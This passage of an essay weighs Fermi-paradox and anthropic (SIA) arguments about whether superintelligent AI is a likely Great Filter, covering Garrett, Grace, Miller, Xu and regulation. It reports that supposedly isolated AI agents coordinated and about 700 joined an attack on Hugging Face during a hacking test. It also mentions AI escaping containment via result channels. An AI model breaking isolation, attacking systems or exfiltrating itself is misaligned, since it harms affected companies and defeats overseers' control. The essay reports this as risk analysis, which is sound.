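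A refuge offers much less protection from a superintelligence, since Garrett himself describes machines as especially well adapted to space. A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars from Earth, so a hostile program could arrive long before any ship. The settlers would also depend on machinery for air and water, which would make them easier to kill than people on Earth.

The value of extra planets depends on whether disasters strike them separately. Suppose that each planet has a 50 percent chance of destruction. Let c be the chance of a disaster that reaches every planet at once, and r the chance that a planet falls to a local disaster if that doesn't happen. The chance of losing all m planets is then

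$$c + (1-c)\,r^m$$

The table compares purely local disasters with a case in which 30 of the 50 percentage points come from an AI that can travel.

| Settled planets | Chance of losing all, if disasters stay local | Chance of losing all, if c is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

These numbers are invented, but in any such example the total risk can't fall below c, however many planets people settle.

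Garrett's test sites might even raise the risk. If five settlements each have a 10 percent chance of producing an AI that is hostile and able to travel, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent.

Isolating an AI is also difficult in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Although an asteroid would be harder to escape from than a data centre, researchers would still need to receive the results of their experiments, and an AI could try to use the same channel to influence them or send out a copy of itself.

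### Grace's argument that AI is less of a threat

Katja Grace drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the silence. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like oneself. It builds on her earlier post, *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010), which concludes that most of the Great Filter is still ahead.

Verendel and Häggström write p for the chance that a planet produces a civilization at our level, and q for the chance that such a civilization becomes visible. Because we see no other civilizations, the product of p and q must be tiny. A larger p means more civilizations at our level and so more observers in our position. SIA therefore favours a large p, which means q must be very small.

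Mark Xu gives an example, based on interviews with Shulman, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. The example assumes that pq must be about 10⁻¹⁰ and initially gives equal weight to each power of ten for p between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. SIA multiplies the weight of each value by p. The range from 0.1 to 1 then has 90 percent of the weight instead of 10 percent, which puts q below one in a billion. Xu adds that the real shift can't go quite so far, because if p were that large we ought to have noticed some neighbours. Grace thought the effect was strong enough to overcome almost any initial doubt, so that even someone who began with a one in a billion belief that half the filter lies ahead would end up fairly confident of a large future filter.

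In *Very Bad News*, Hanson writes that he has drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity and is "far more eager to improve our refuges".

Grace applied the same reasoning to AI in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, a blog post from about 2010. She considers an AI that escapes human control and then rearranges as much of the universe as it can reach to suit its own goals. Her argument has five steps:

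1. If such an AI came from Earth, our planet would have passed the entire Great Filter.
2. Nobody seems to have rearranged our part of the universe, so we would be the first civilization whose light could have reached us to get this far.
3. The whole filter would therefore be behind us.
4. SIA favours hypotheses on which many civilizations reach our stage, so it favours a filter that is mostly ahead.
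5. SIA therefore counts against such an AI, by a factor equal to the extra filtering that must lie in our past if the AI is coming.

The second step uses the visibility objection as a premise about our own future. Grace writes that we are less likely to colonize space peacefully and also "less likely to horribly colonize it".

An invented example shows the size of the effect. In one world, one civilization reaches our stage and expands, with an even chance that a hostile AI leads the expansion. In the other, a million civilizations reach our stage and none expands. If we initially consider the two worlds equally likely, the chance that a hostile AI will spread from Earth is 25 percent. SIA makes the second world a million times more likely than the first, which lowers that chance to about one in two million.

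Grace thinks that even without the self-indication assumption (SIA), the silence is slight evidence against our developing an AI that spreads through space. A very large total filter is evidence for larger obstacles both in our past and in our future, and such an AI requires the future obstacles to be tiny.

In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, from November 2010, she sorts other dangers in the same way. A disaster that destroys the whole observable universe can't be the filter, because if it had happened to anyone else we wouldn't be here. A disaster that leaves something able to colonize space can't be the filter either, and she puts superintelligence, a repressive worldwide dictatorship and a slow loss of human values in this group. SIA raises the probability only of disasters that can be filters, so she concludes that anyone who accepts SIA should give those a higher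 priority.

Her argument doesn't cover every danger from AI. A nuclear war that AI helped to start could be a filter, because it would leave no machines to spread, and SIA makes such a war more likely. Someone who accepted SIA would therefore worry more about the war Garrett describes and less about the superintelligence in his abstract. They would care more about keeping AI out of nuclear command than about slowing superintelligence.

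### Miller's two dangers

Miller (*Foresight*, online 2018, print 2019) uses Bayesian models to examine what we should conclude from evidence for two dangers when we know that at most one of them can strike us. His examples are unfriendly AI and the Great Filter, which exclude each other if the AI would expand visibly. He finds that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make us more optimistic about our long-term survival than convincing evidence for only one.

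This can happen even though more evidence of danger seems like it should be worse news. To illustrate with numbers that are not Miller's, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a late filter will stop us, a 20 percent chance that a hostile, expanding AI will, and a 60 percent chance that neither will. Suppose also that our methods of judging such dangers have an 80 percent chance of being sound, in which case they produce a warning if and only if a danger is real. Otherwise the methods are worthless, and each warning has a 50 percent chance of appearing whether or not the danger is real.

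| Warnings that appear | Chance of a late filter | Chance of a hostile AI | Chance of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| Late filter only | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| Hostile AI only | 5% | 81% | 14% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 60% |

A single warning is probably right. Two warnings can't both be right, so if both appear, the methods must be worthless, and the chance that neither danger will occur returns to its initial 60 percent.

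The second warning is good news only if both warnings come from the same methods. If each comes from a separate method with its own 80 percent chance of being sound, the chance of neither danger is 25 percent after one warning and 14 percent after both, so the second warning is bad news. Separate methods seem closer to the real situation. The case for a late filter comes from astronomy and from rules such as SIA, while the case that AI is dangerous comes mostly from studying AI, and a mistake in one would not usually affect the other.

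### Rejecting SIA

The simplest reply to Grace is to reject SIA. Xu explains the standard objection to SIA with Bostrom's thought experiment. Two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Physicists are preparing a cheap experiment to decide between them, and a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd, and Grace's argument relies on the same kind of step.

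Xu also quotes an example by Olson and Ord that applies SIA to an engineering question. Someone thinks civilizations are equally likely to expand at a tenth or nine tenths of the speed of light. Slower expansion leaves room for about 1,000 times as many civilizations at our stage, so under SIA this person becomes 99.9 percent sure of the lower speed without any research on spacecraft.

Grace treated the matter as unsettled. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), she compared three rules for reasoning about one's own existence and noted that at most one of them is correct. She found that all three basically imply larger obstacles ahead than we would otherwise expect, a result she summarizes in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*. So rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily remove the late filter.

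The rules give less consistent results for AI. The main alternative to SIA is the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers. Grace found that if the class includes AIs, this assumption makes an AI that spreads through space much less likely, because if there were going to be one, we would expect to be among its countless machines. If the class excludes AIs, the assumption makes such an AI more likely, by the same reasoning as Bailey's Doomsday argument. There is no agreed way to choose the class.

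### Following SIA further

Xu's own objection is that SIA, applied consistently, doesn't favour a late filter. A civilization that spread between galaxies could simulate earlier history, including people with the same experiences as us. If it produced a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as young civilizations do, SIA would favour a universe with expansion and simulations by a trillion to one. We would then probably be in a simulation, and SIA would give us no strong view about whether civilizations outside it face a late filter.

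This removes the reassurance about AI. A universe in which many young civilizations all fail to expand has fewer simulations, so it is less likely under SIA. Someone who finds the simulation argument too strange to accept has a reason to distrust SIA, and therefore Grace's original argument. Xu doesn't endorse SIA either and only examines what follows from it.

Other critics have questioned what the silence implies even if SIA is right. *SIA won't doom you*, whose author had at first accepted Grace's model, argues that all reasoning about the filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old the Galaxy is. If technical civilizations became possible only recently, few have had time to expand, so a weaker filter is enough to explain an empty sky.

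Expanding civilizations may also be too far away for us to see. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes a possible universe with many of them, where the median time until one becomes visible from Earth is about 1.5 billion years and the chance that its light arrives in the next century is one in twenty million. In this study, SIA strongly favours such a future, so Grace may be wrong to infer from SIA and an empty sky that expansion is very rare. The example doesn't show whether an AI from Earth would expand.

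### An early filter

Without SIA, the silence has little bearing on AI, because the filter may well be early, as Sandberg and colleagues argued.

Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that civilizations are rare, 45 percent that they are common and usually expand, and 5 percent that they are common but always fall silent. This person thinks a hostile AI has a 10 percent chance of spreading from Earth in the first two cases and no chance in the third. The total chance is 9.5 percent before this person looks at the sky. Seeing an empty sky rules out the second case and lowers the total to 9.1 percent.

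*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* reaches a more comforting conclusion by assuming that we are not unique. Something must then stop civilizations like ours before they grow by another five to seven powers of ten. It may be self-destruction, but it can't be an AI that consumes everything within reach. The paper therefore finds good reason to worry about the Great Filter and none to worry about that kind of AI.

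Bailey also assumes that the Earth is typical, but he concludes that AI is a likely candidate for the filter and that governments should consider a moratorium on some AI research. The two authors start from the same premise but give opposite advice because they disagree about whether the AI would be visible. Neither can rule out an early filter by assuming that the Earth is typical, because observers always find themselves on inhabited planets, however rare those are.

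### The evidence on Earth

Grace's argument gives a starting estimate for civilizations at our stage, but we know much more than that about our own. A doctor may start with the average risk for a patient's age, but the patient's test results soon matter more. Similarly, if we saw an AI building factories on the Moon, we would conclude that it was expanding, even if the starting odds against that had been a million to one.

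The case for regulation can rest on this kind of evidence, whether or not intelligent life has ever existed on another planet. It requires that AI systems are gaining abilities quickly, sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and could do great harm. The doubling times that METR measured support the first point, and the Hugging Face attack supports the second. The third is partly a forecast, but regulation doesn't require certainty, since even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

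The attack is evidence about real systems, and engineers and regulators can respond by changing how companies test and contain them. The absence of alien signals gives them nothing so specific to work on. But the attack doesn't show that AI will exterminate anybody. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

Other civilizations can still be a useful way to introduce the subject. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, begins *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes we had their answer, but he worries about whether human institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will give them, and that worry would be reasonable even if there were no aliens.

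The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, under a law that entered into force in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026), and is far from the strict global rules that Garrett wants.
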